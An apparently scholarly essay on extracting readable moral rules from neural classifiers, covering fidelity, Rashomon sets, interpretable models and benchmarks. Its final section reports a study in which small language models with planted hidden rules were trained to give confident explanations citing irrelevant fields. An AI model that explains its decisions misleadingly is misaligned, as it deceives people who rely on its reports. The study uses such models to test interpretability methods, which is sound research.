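No model can predict every choice when people disagree, however much data it has, so an accuracy of 77% may be better than it seems. If 78% of players save the pregnant woman, the best possible prediction for that dilemma is right 78% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling across all dilemmas by predicting the most common answer to each one, which matched 80.4% of choices. This estimate is probably too high, because they used the same choices to find the most common answer and to score it. If people are evenly split on a dilemma and only five have answered, the majority answer will match 69% of those five on average, but only half of new players. The true ceiling may therefore be close to the network's 76.8%, in which case most of the remaining errors reflect disagreement among players, not missing rules.

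Fidelity has no such ceiling, because the network gives one answer to each dilemma and a set of rules could match them all. But Agrawal and colleagues refitted their rules to the players' choices each time and never reported how often the rules agreed with the network. Since the rules and the network were both 76.8% accurate, the rules' fidelity could be anywhere from 53.6% to 100%. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to explain people, so neither of Zhou's two goals quite fits their work.

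The published errors give some indication of the rules' fidelity. The largest listed gap between the rules' probability and the network's fell from 0.43 at the start to 0.28 after four rounds. In the dilemma with the 0.28 gap, the rules predicted that 56% of players would sacrifice the left side and the network predicted 28%, so the two still gave opposite verdicts. Fitting the same 28 or 211 weights to the network's answers would be an easy way to measure fidelity properly.

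The dilemmas also make short rules easier to find than they would be elsewhere, because 42 numbers describe each dilemma completely and none of them represents promises, motives or consent. A particularist could fairly object that the game leaves out most of the features that might change whether a reason counts for or against an action. Even with these features left out, each round of fitting revealed more exceptions.

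Rules fitted to pooled choices may also not describe any individual player. If half the players always saved the young and the other half always saved whoever was crossing legally, the fitted model would give some weight to both age and legality, even though no player traded one off against the other.

### Rules for one person at a time

Studies of kidney allocation examine individual people's judgments. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

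Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Weights also changed with the context. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other respects. For hard choices, some relied on one important feature and others awarded points. Most said assigning weights resembled what they did, but they could give only relative weights, not exact ones. Four changed their minds about a feature or a judgment while explaining it, and six were unsure of their decisions.

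Keswani and colleagues conclude that a simple weighted sum cannot represent thresholds or changing weights, and that covering all moral situations with decision rules might take "an infeasibly large number of rules". They are right about sums of the raw numbers, but their interviews cannot establish the claim about the number of rules, since each participant judged only three pairs and nobody counted the rules needed. Thresholds are easy to write as rules; for example, "has any dependents" is one condition. Changing opinions are a more serious problem, because there may be no settled rule to find. Keswani and colleagues chose two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study had often answered them differently on different occasions.

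Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for thresholds and changing weights. It first converts each feature into a score, then adds up the scores and compares the patients:

P(A) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Moral Machine formula. The function hᵢ can be any curve that never changes direction, including a step at a threshold. One feature may also change the curves for the others. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in two existing studies and tested it on the 30% of choices they held back.

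| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The two-stage model was not meaningfully more accurate than logistic regression, since the standard deviations were about five or six points. Trees did clearly worse, as we would expect if people add up several considerations. The two-stage model's main advantage is that we can learn more from it about how a person decides. For participant P4, dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression identified the most important features but missed the thresholds and the interaction. The two-stage model predicted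 78% of P4's choices correctly, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a tree.

P4's rules are short enough to learn, but they leave more than a fifth of the choices unexplained, and we can't tell how much of that is due to P4's own inconsistency. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that P4 reasons this way. Simulated decision-makers provide better evidence, because Cousins and colleagues wrote their rules themselves. One gave a point to patients who had waited more than six years, and the fitted curve rose at about six years.

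In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead pooled the choices of 132 people. A decision tree predicted 77.6% of unseen choices, a small neural network 76.6%, and the best of four language models 76.7% after extra training on the same data. These scores are well below the 90% for individual models. The comparison is rough because the patients and features differed, but we would expect such a gap if people follow different rules.

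Dickerson and colleagues also studied how language models choose without extra training, and found that some followed very simple rules. They compared eight patient profiles, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from cancer. Two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of the other features. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the patient who drank less. People usually put age first too, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank often and was in remission from cancer. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 differ in age, so "choose the younger patient" determines more than half of the DeepSeek models' answers. This is evidence against absent codification for these models, but only for dilemmas with these three yes-or-no features.

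### Judgments about open-ended language

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, takes almost any short description of an act and judges whether the act is acceptable. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations without giving it general principles. Delphi gave the expected judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples. Its judgments also changed with context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

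Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, argue that if Delphi can generalise to new situations, it must have learned some general principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith made the same inference about people, and Tsu's replies to them apply here too. To find these principles, Fraser and colleagues adapted psychological questionnaires for Delphi and worded many of the statements in several ways. Delphi's answers gave most importance to personal autonomy, care and fairness. The answers agreed with every statement about treating all people's welfare equally and with none about harming someone for the greater good.

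Fraser and colleagues then used these results to predict Delphi's answers to short stories, which is close to a test of fidelity. The principle against harming one person to help others gave the right prediction in nine of ten stories. The exception was the trolley problem, in which pulling a switch kills one worker instead of five. Delphi answered "It's ok". The nine correct predictions are limited evidence, because the principle predicts the same answer in all ten stories. Fraser and colleagues also expected Delphi to accept acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, because its answers put autonomy first. Delphi classified all five such acts as wrong. It also rejected both the claim that an action that follows tradition can never be wrong and the claim that such an action may be wrong.

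Fraser and colleagues did not extract a full set of rules from Delphi or measure fidelity on a large sample. Gajcin and colleagues extracted written rules from two language models that classify free text, but fidelity was low on some data sets.

Researchers could apply Agrawal and colleagues' Moral Machine method to Delphi. They would write some rules, collect the sentences on which Delphi's answers differ from the rules' answers, and name what those sentences have in common. The naming would be much harder than it was for the Moral Machine, because no list of 42 numbers describes everything a sentence might mention. A rule about killing bears needs a feature for the purpose of the killing, and the next group of errors may need a feature nobody has thought to record.

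## Checking whether different rules fit equally well

Two of the models that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine choices, one with 28 weights and one with 181 features, explain the choices differently but were almost equally accurate, so their scores give little reason to prefer either. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people describe the same crime very differently.

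There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables to predict a quantity, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three equations that have no variable in common. Breiman also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. Training one small network 100 times from different starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

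### How far two faithful rule sets can differ

Suppose two rule sets each have fidelity f to the same network. Wherever they give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the network. Each differs from it on a share 1 − f of cases, so

disagreement between the rule sets ≤ (1 − f) + (1 − f) = 2(1 − f)

Two rule sets with 94% fidelity can disagree with each other on up to 12% of cases. Their disagreement reaches 12% if they never differ from the network on the same case. If they differ from it on exactly the same cases and there are only two possible answers, the rule sets always agree with each other.

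The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. Two rule sets with perfect fidelity on the test cases can still disagree on every case of a kind that the test left out.

### Listing the near-optimal trees

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it using a score that counts both errors and size:

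Obj(t) = share of cases that tree t gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

If t* is the tree with the lowest score, the Rashomon set is every tree t for which

Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*)

Here λ is the penalty for each leaf and ε is the margin allowed. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and is wrong on 10% of cases, so its score is 0.15. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.165. A tree with seven leaves and 9% errors scores 0.16 and belongs to the set, while one with four leaves and 13% errors scores 0.17 and does not. To study a network, we use its answers as the labels, so the share of errors becomes 1 − fidelity.

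*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) distinguishes models that do well on the whole population of cases from models that do well on a particular unseen sample. Xin and colleagues' definition uses the training cases, so researchers also need to check the listed trees on unseen cases.

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees up to four questions deep, too many to check one by one. Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, instead builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the best (lowest) score that any completed version could reach, assuming that the remaining branches make only unavoidable errors. Some errors are unavoidable because two cases can have identical features but different labels. If that score is over the limit, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. It stores each shared branch only once,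 and it can draw trees at random when the whole set is too large to store.

The sets can be enormous. TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees for Monk2, an artificial problem related to the cartoon robots of MONK-3. For COMPAS, a data set on whether released prisoners were arrested again, it found about a trillion trees with a small leaf penalty and a 15% margin.

Later programs are much faster. The one in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the best trees first, so a user can stop at any point. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduced RESPLIT, an approximate method that searches quickly for good upper parts of trees, then uses TreeFARMS to complete them. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAXIS, which replaces TreeFARMS's guaranteed limits with quick estimates of how well a tree could be completed.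 It can therefore miss some trees, but it found more than 98% on average for every data set where the exact list was available for comparison. On a data set with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took about 34 hours. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends listing to continuous features and counts the cases for which trees in the set give conflicting answers.

### An invented example: harm or consent

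The following moral classifier is invented. Its test set has 200 acts. In 100 of them, such as thefts and assaults, someone suffers harm without having consented. In the other 100, nobody suffers harm and everyone affected has consented. The network forbids all of the first group and permits all of the second. Two extractions produce different lists:

- **Harm list:** If the act harms someone, it is impermissible. Otherwise, it is permissible.
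- **Consent list:** If someone affected did not consent, the act is impermissible. Otherwise, it is permissible.

Both lists have a fidelity of 100% and the same length, so these scores cannot distinguish them. They give different answers for a boxing match in which both fighters agreed to fight and both get hurt, and for a case in which someone secretly reads a flatmate's diary with no consequences.

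| Act | Harm list | Consent list | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Lending a friend a book | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Boxing match | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Secretly reading a diary | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |

The diary shows that the consent list is also wrong, though anyone who stopped after the boxing match would have chosen it. A third rule fits all four acts: an act is impermissible if it harms someone who did not consent.

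### Repeating the extraction

The first check is to extract rules from the same network several times, with new generated cases and new random seeds. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) did this 100 times with a random forest, a large collection of trees whose combined votes give the answer. At each point in the surrogate tree, their program generated more cases until a fresh sample would probably have led to the same question. In a simulation, the surrogate trees varied in structure when the program could generate only 10,000 cases per question, but all had the same structure when it could generate a million. The surrogate trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases, and raising the limit made little difference to this, so the instability could not be detected from fidelity alone. TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 cases per question may often be too low for a stable tree.

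Real data can be harder. For a depression questionnaire with 88 questions, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 generated cases per question, and the most common structure still appeared in only 86 of 100 trees.

Recent evidence on rules written by language models is less encouraging. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied small language models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules about buying cars. One language model wrote a rule based on ten of a trained model's decisions and scores for how much each fact about the car mattered. A second language model used this rule to predict 90 more decisions. When the hidden rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, five runs gave the same rule in slightly different words, and every prediction was correct.

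The results were much less stable when the hidden rule depended on fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Three of the five runs produced rules based mainly on interior and price, which predicted 76–87% of decisions. Another run produced a rule that used fuel economy alone and predicted 57%. The remaining rule depended on whether an odd number of three conditions held, and it predicted 47%. Price recurred even though it was not in the hidden rule, so a condition that recurs across runs is not necessarily one that the model uses. Wang and colleagues present these runs as examples, which do not establish how often extraction is unstable.

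Even perfect agreement between runs is limited evidence that no other rules fit equally well, because an extraction program may keep finding the same few rules and missing the rest. On Monk2, Xin and colleagues ran ordinary tree-building methods on many subsets of the data. These methods found at most about 20,000 distinct trees, while TreeFARMS found 100 million, and most of the trees they produced were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Where the features allow it, listing the near-optimal trees is therefore a better check than rerunning one program.

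### Comparing the rules and their reasons

Rules that look different may be logically equivalent. One decision tree might test for harm and then consent, and another might test for consent and then harm, but both forbid an act only if it causes harm without consent. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) show that a common measure of importance can score one condition twice as high as the other in one such tree and reverse the scores in the equivalent tree. Reading the order of the tests as a moral ranking would be a similar mistake.

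McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a minimal set of conditions that are sufficient for each answer. Two trees have the same converted form exactly when they give the same answer for every combination of features. Many of the near-optimal trees were duplicates, but many different rules remained. On COMPAS, the conversion reduced an average of 12,785 near-optimal trees to 2,135 different rules, and on a data set about accepting coupons, it reduced 666 to 55.

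If the rules really do differ, researchers need to compare the features the rules use with those the network uses. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of explaining random forests on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 benchmark data sets. For classification, the rule-extraction method inTrees did best overall on the benchmarks. But in the simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree best matched the forest's use of variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest. To run the same test on the invented classifier, researchers would delete the statement that the boxers agreed to fight and see whether the network's answer changes.

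Some differences between networks don't show up in their behaviour. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies to copy the same expert and verified that they behaved identically, so any remaining differences could be found only by examining the networks' internals.

### Querying where the candidates disagree

The next step is to search for cases on which the candidate rules give different answers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) mentions an early version of this idea, a 2016 search for two well-fitting models whose predictions differ as much as possible. For short rules over listed features, a program can find every combination of feature values on which the rules disagree. When there are many candidates, the best case to test is one that divides them evenly, because the network's output then eliminates half. Twelve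 such tests could in principle narrow 2,135 rules to one, but only if the network's own rule is among them.

Researchers then query the network on several realistic versions of each combination. The boxing match alone would not be enough, since the network might have a separate exception for sport. Tattoos and painful medical treatment also combine harm with consent, and borrowing a neighbour's bicycle and returning it unnoticed resembles the diary case. Researchers should also hold some of these cases back to test the rule about harm without consent, because they derived that rule from the network's answers.

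### What several moral rules could mean

Several lists may match a moral classifier equally well, just as different constitutions can reconstruct people's choices equally well in Clifford and colleagues' work. These lists may be the same rule in different words. McTavish and colleagues' conversion can settle whether they are when the rules use fixed features, but rules written in ordinary moral words are harder to compare. If "harm" covers only injuries that people did not agree to, the boxing match is harmless. If it also covers invasions of privacy, reading the diary is harmful. The harm list then gives the same four verdicts as the consent list, and both are wrong about the diary.

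Researchers can test whether two lists of rules give the same verdicts by asking people who have not seen the network's verdicts to apply both lists to new and varied acts. If the verdicts almost never differ, the lists are equivalent for prediction. A particularist could still fairly object that the lists are not the same moral explanation, because "it hurt him" and "he never agreed to it" are different reasons. Collecting more verdicts would not answer that objection.

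Another possibility is that the data were too limited to distinguish the candidate rules. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect partly to information lost when data are used to represent the world. In the car experiment, ten yes-or-no decisions could by themselves distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, far fewer than one can write with several features and adjustable thresholds. If this explanation is right, more queries should eliminate most of the candidates, provided the candidates disagree on those queries. For example, another million cases of theft and book lending would not distinguish a rule based on harm from one based on consent.

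The reading most favourable to particularism is that none of the lists is the network's rule. The evidence for it would be a network that matches one list on some of the disputed cases and another list on the rest, even after researchers have gathered plenty of data and ruled out differences of wording. The invented classifier did this, but it followed a short rule that neither extraction had found. To support the claim that no rule codifies the network's behaviour, revised lists, including ones with other vocabularies and forms, would have to keep failing on new cases.

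The large number of competing rules is weak evidence for that conclusion. In Monk2, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have their first listed value. Although this rule is short, there are about 100 million near-optimal trees, partly because trees represent counting rules poorly. Any exact rule also has many near-copies, since adding a pointless exception that affects 1% of cases leaves its fidelity at 99%. Vidal and Ferry regard the abundance of good models as an opportunity, because some may be simpler than the rest.

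A brief search found no study that applies these checks to a moral classifier. The Moral Machine would be a good place to start. A program could find the dilemmas on which the 28-weight model and the 181-feature model disagree most, and researchers could then check which model's predictions are closer to the neural network's.

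## Training a readable model directly and comparing its accuracy

Researchers can also train a short set of rules directly on the original labels and compare its accuracy with the network's on unseen cases. Suppose a network is right on 85% of cases, and no list of ten rules agrees with it on more than 80%. If ten rules trained on the labels are also right on 85%, the low fidelity is a property of this particular network. It is very little evidence that the task itself, whether in medicine, lending or morality, is too intricate for ten rules.

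### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people who make important decisions should normally use the directly trained model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a surrogate can never be both completely faithful and useful, because a completely faithful one could replace the network. A surrogate that agrees with the network in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%.

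A surrogate may also rely on different features from the model it imitates. US courts use COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the data set of the same name, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the formula could have matched the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

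Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

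According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS and has similar rates of false alarms and misses, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one.

However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid as evidence that such tools predict no better than people without expertise. COMPAS is also not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short list can replace a long, secret questionnaire, but not that it can match a neural network's accuracy.

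In a 2018 credit-scoring contest held by the company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that the readable and black-box models performed equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes an earlier FICO result in which Bruce Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed a network with 2,000 weights.

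Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms produced results within 1% of each other. But readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

These are good reasons for a court or a bank to prefer a readable model. They don't help someone who wants to know how an existing moral classifier works, because replacing it doesn't explain it. Rules copied from a network are also sometimes better than rules learned directly from the labels. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's, and Kodavanti and colleagues report that rule sets copied from a network often outperformed rule sets of the same form evolved directly from the data. Rudin would object that C4.5 is a poor representative of directly trained trees.

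### Optimal trees, additive models and scoring systems

C4.5 chooses one question at a time and never revises the earlier ones. Rudin warns that programs like this might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, so a good small tree may exist even when they fail to find one. Xin and colleagues score a tree by combining its errors with its number of leaves, and the optimal sparse tree is the one with the lowest score. CORELS minimises the same kind of score for rule lists, counting rules instead of leaves, and it took less than a minute to find the best list for Broward County. These trees and lists are guaranteed to be optimal only on the training cases. The penalty for size also excludes rare exceptions. If each leaf adds 0.01 to the score, an exception that affects fewer than 1% of cases never gets its own leaf, because the leaf would raise the score by more than the corrected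 errors would lower it.

An additive model gives each feature its own curve, called a shape function, and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the score into a probability, as in the Moral Machine formula. A linear model uses a straight line for every input, so the risk of arrest must change by the same amount with each year of age. A shape function can show the risk falling with age and then leveling off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a leading model of this type developed at Microsoft Research.

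An additive model needs an extra term for a pair of features when one reverses the effect of the other, as when enjoyment counts in favour of a kind act but against a cruel one. A reader can inspect each curve separately, but a model with 50 features has 50 curves, so it may be readable without being a codification.

A scoring system is simple enough to use by hand, because each condition adds or subtracts a whole number of points. A program called RiskSLIM chooses the points, from −10 to 10, and pays a penalty for each condition it uses. One of its systems predicts arrest within three years of release from five conditions about age and prior arrests. For instance, being aged 18 to 24 adds a point, having at least two prior arrests adds another, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The published risks fit the formula

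P(arrest) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so a score of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73% and 4 means 95%. Unlike trees, scoring systems can also count cheaply: "at least 8 of these 15 conditions hold" needs one point per condition and a threshold of eight. For a network that weighs contributory standards, a scoring system is therefore a much stronger competitor than a tree.

### Why noise favours simple models

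Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and two people may judge the same dilemma differently. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of noise explains why simple models so often do well:

1. Noise in the labels makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. As a result, models that look good on the training data do worse on new data.
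3. Analysts notice this when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler class.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models belongs to the Rashomon set, so an even simpler model that performs well is likely to exist.

We can see part of the effect with some arithmetic. If a model is wrong on a share e of cases and we flip a random share ρ of the labels, its error becomes

e′ = e + ρ(1 − 2e)

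With 20% of labels flipped, a model that was wrong on 5% of cases appears wrong on 23%, and one that was wrong on 10% appears wrong on 26%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three, so a four-point margin that excluded the second model now includes it. The models also become harder to tell apart in a small sample. With 300 cases, the standard error of the first model's measured error rises from 1.3 points to 2.4.

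In experiments on 12 data sets, Semenova and colleagues added noise to up to a quarter of the labels, and the number of near-optimal trees rose on average. They also proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 data sets. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that it is easy to construct cases with extremely few good models.

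This is a reason to expect that some simple models will predict well, but not that any will be faithful to a network. A classifier like Guarini's always gives the same answer to the same case, so its answers contain no such noise, even if its training labels did.

Noise also limits what we can infer about morality from equal accuracy. If people's verdicts vary a lot, the data may contain too little information for either the rules or the network to capture a rare exception. The two would then score equally well even if the exception were real.

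### How large the gap is on tables

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for models that learn from tables, which has 51 data sets. One of its measures is improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the data sets. Lower scores are better. *TabAbax* (2026) gives these results from October 2026:

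| Model | Type | Improvability, classification | Improvability, predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 20.0% | 11.2% |
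| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Additive model | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 33.1% | 38.8% |

Boosted trees add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On classification, the additive model performs only slightly worse than boosted trees and the ordinary neural network. If the additive model had an AUC of 0.850 on some task, these averages would suggest roughly 0.856 for CatBoost and 0.879 for LimiX-2, though the gap varies between data sets. The additive model falls further behind when predicting a number, and the linear model does badly on both kinds of task.

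The foundation models' lead is recent. In the original *TabArena* results, a tuned neural network and LightGBM ranked above the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL, but by October 2026 foundation models held the first ten places. *TabTune* (2025) had reported that foundation models were typically 2–4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Rudin argued in a 2025 essay that complex neural networks don't help much with many noisy problems. The newer *TabArena* results count against a strong version of that claim, although some of the benchmark's data sets may contain little noise.

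The leaderboard includes no single small trees or short rule lists. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested small trees, at most six questions deep, and other readable methods on 216 data sets. On the 79 classification tasks, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, but most of the other methods' scores overlapped heavily, and the ranking depended on the data set. For predicting numbers, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression did best, while trees and linear models were well behind. The study had no black-box model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model, but its results are a good reason to try several readable forms.

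On some tasks, a readable model loses almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, 0.8432 for a neural network, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL. Yet the additive model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, compared with about 0.99 for the tree-based models. A readable model can therefore match a network's accuracy but still describe it poorly.

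On other tasks, readable models are less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features easier to read. The network outperformed fully readable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, did slightly better still on three of them. Researchers who introduce a new method may tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so the size of the network's advantage is uncertain.

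### Images, language and moral judgment

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language. A short rule about raw pixels couldn't realistically compete with them. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new photograph, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of training photographs and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a person couldn't apply the method without the network, which is also true of the voting rule that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFNv2.

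The 2025 essay attributes the difference between images and tables mainly to noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, but nobody can predict with certainty who will be arrested. The features seem to matter at least as much. The artificial robots in Monk2 follow an exact rule without noise, and the rule is short because the features suit it.

Moral judgment can resemble either group, depending on how researchers present the cases. The Moral Machine describes each dilemma with a few dozen meaningful numbers, and players often disagree, so its data resemble the tables on which readable models do well. A model with 28 weights came within 0.3 points of the network's accuracy on that data. Delphi takes free text as input, with no fixed list of features, and most people would probably agree on many of its everyday cases, so noise does less to narrow the gap between simple models and networks.

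The gap in the Moral Machine is small partly because the network was also limited to the coded features. Researchers could measure how much accuracy coding loses by training three models on the same written cases. One network would take the full text as input, while a second network and a scoring system would take only a list of coded features. Suppose they were right on 90%, 78% and 77% of unseen cases, respectively. Coding the cases would then have lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and replacing the network with a scoring system would have lowered it by only one more. A particularist could fairly say that the moral difficulty lies in those 12 points, but better features might recover some of them.

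### Running the comparison fairly

Rudin points out that changing one algorithm's settings can affect accuracy more than switching to another algorithm. Reviewers also often reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers a reason to neglect the simpler models they compare against. Researchers can guard against this by settling several things before they look at the test results:

- All the models should get the same features, the same division into training and test cases, and a similar tuning effort. Billa and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 50 rounds of tuning per setting.
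- The readable models should include an optimal tree or rule list, an additive model and a scoring system. Beating a tree-building program from 1984 is weak evidence that a task needs a network.
- The directly trained rules and the extracted rules should have the same size limit.
- The researchers should state how small a difference counts as a tie. The cardiovascular study chose 0.005 in advance and required the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin. One gap of 0.0042 failed this test because its interval ran from 0.0031 to 0.0053.

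The last requirement matters because a small study may find no significant difference between two models that really do differ.

Researchers should also report how often the directly trained model agrees with the network, since any two competent models will agree on the easy cases. On the heart data, the accuracies of C4.5's tree and the network differed so much that the two could have agreed on at most 86.5% of patients. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1%, so it captured something about the network that C4.5 did not learn from the labels. If a directly trained tree of the same size had also agreed with the network on 94% of patients, TREPAN's fidelity would mostly show that all three models had learned the same task.

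## Testing extraction on networks whose rule is known

When an extraction method finds no short set of rules that matches a network, either the network follows no short rules or the method missed them. Researchers can test the method by training a network to follow a rule they wrote themselves, then trying to extract it. If the method misses that rule, its failure on another network is weak evidence that the other network follows no short rules.

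### Hidden rules in 720 language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 small language models. These included the car-buying models whose extracted rules varied from run to run. Other models chose films or judged whether a request violated a policy. Every case had ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and fuel economy, and every hidden rule was a decision tree with one to four questions, each about a different field. The researchers kept only models that gave their tree's answer in more than 95% of new cases.

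A third of the models learned to add a correct explanation to each answer. Another third learned to give a confident explanation that mentioned only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to give no explanation.

The language model GPT-5.1 wrote each rule from ten randomly chosen decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 others. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the output of a tool that reads the small model's internals. Zhong and colleagues call the score accuracy, but it measures fidelity, because they compare the predictions with the small model's answers. These are the results for models trained without explanations:

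| Information used | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Examples and RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Examples and gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% |
| Examples and sparse features | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Examples and logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
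| Answer of the most similar example, no rule | 72.8% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

For trees with four questions, the extracted rules were hardly better than no rule at all.

When the small models' own explanations were correct, they raised fidelity, averaged over all tree sizes, from 73.0% with examples alone to 81.8%. Misleading explanations lowered it slightly, from 75.0% to 73.1%.

Only two internal tools helped consistently, and both estimate how much each field affects the answer. The gradient tool calculates how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the numbers representing a field changed slightly. RelP traces the answer back through the layers to the fields that contributed to it. Sparse features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into likely next words, made no reliable difference.

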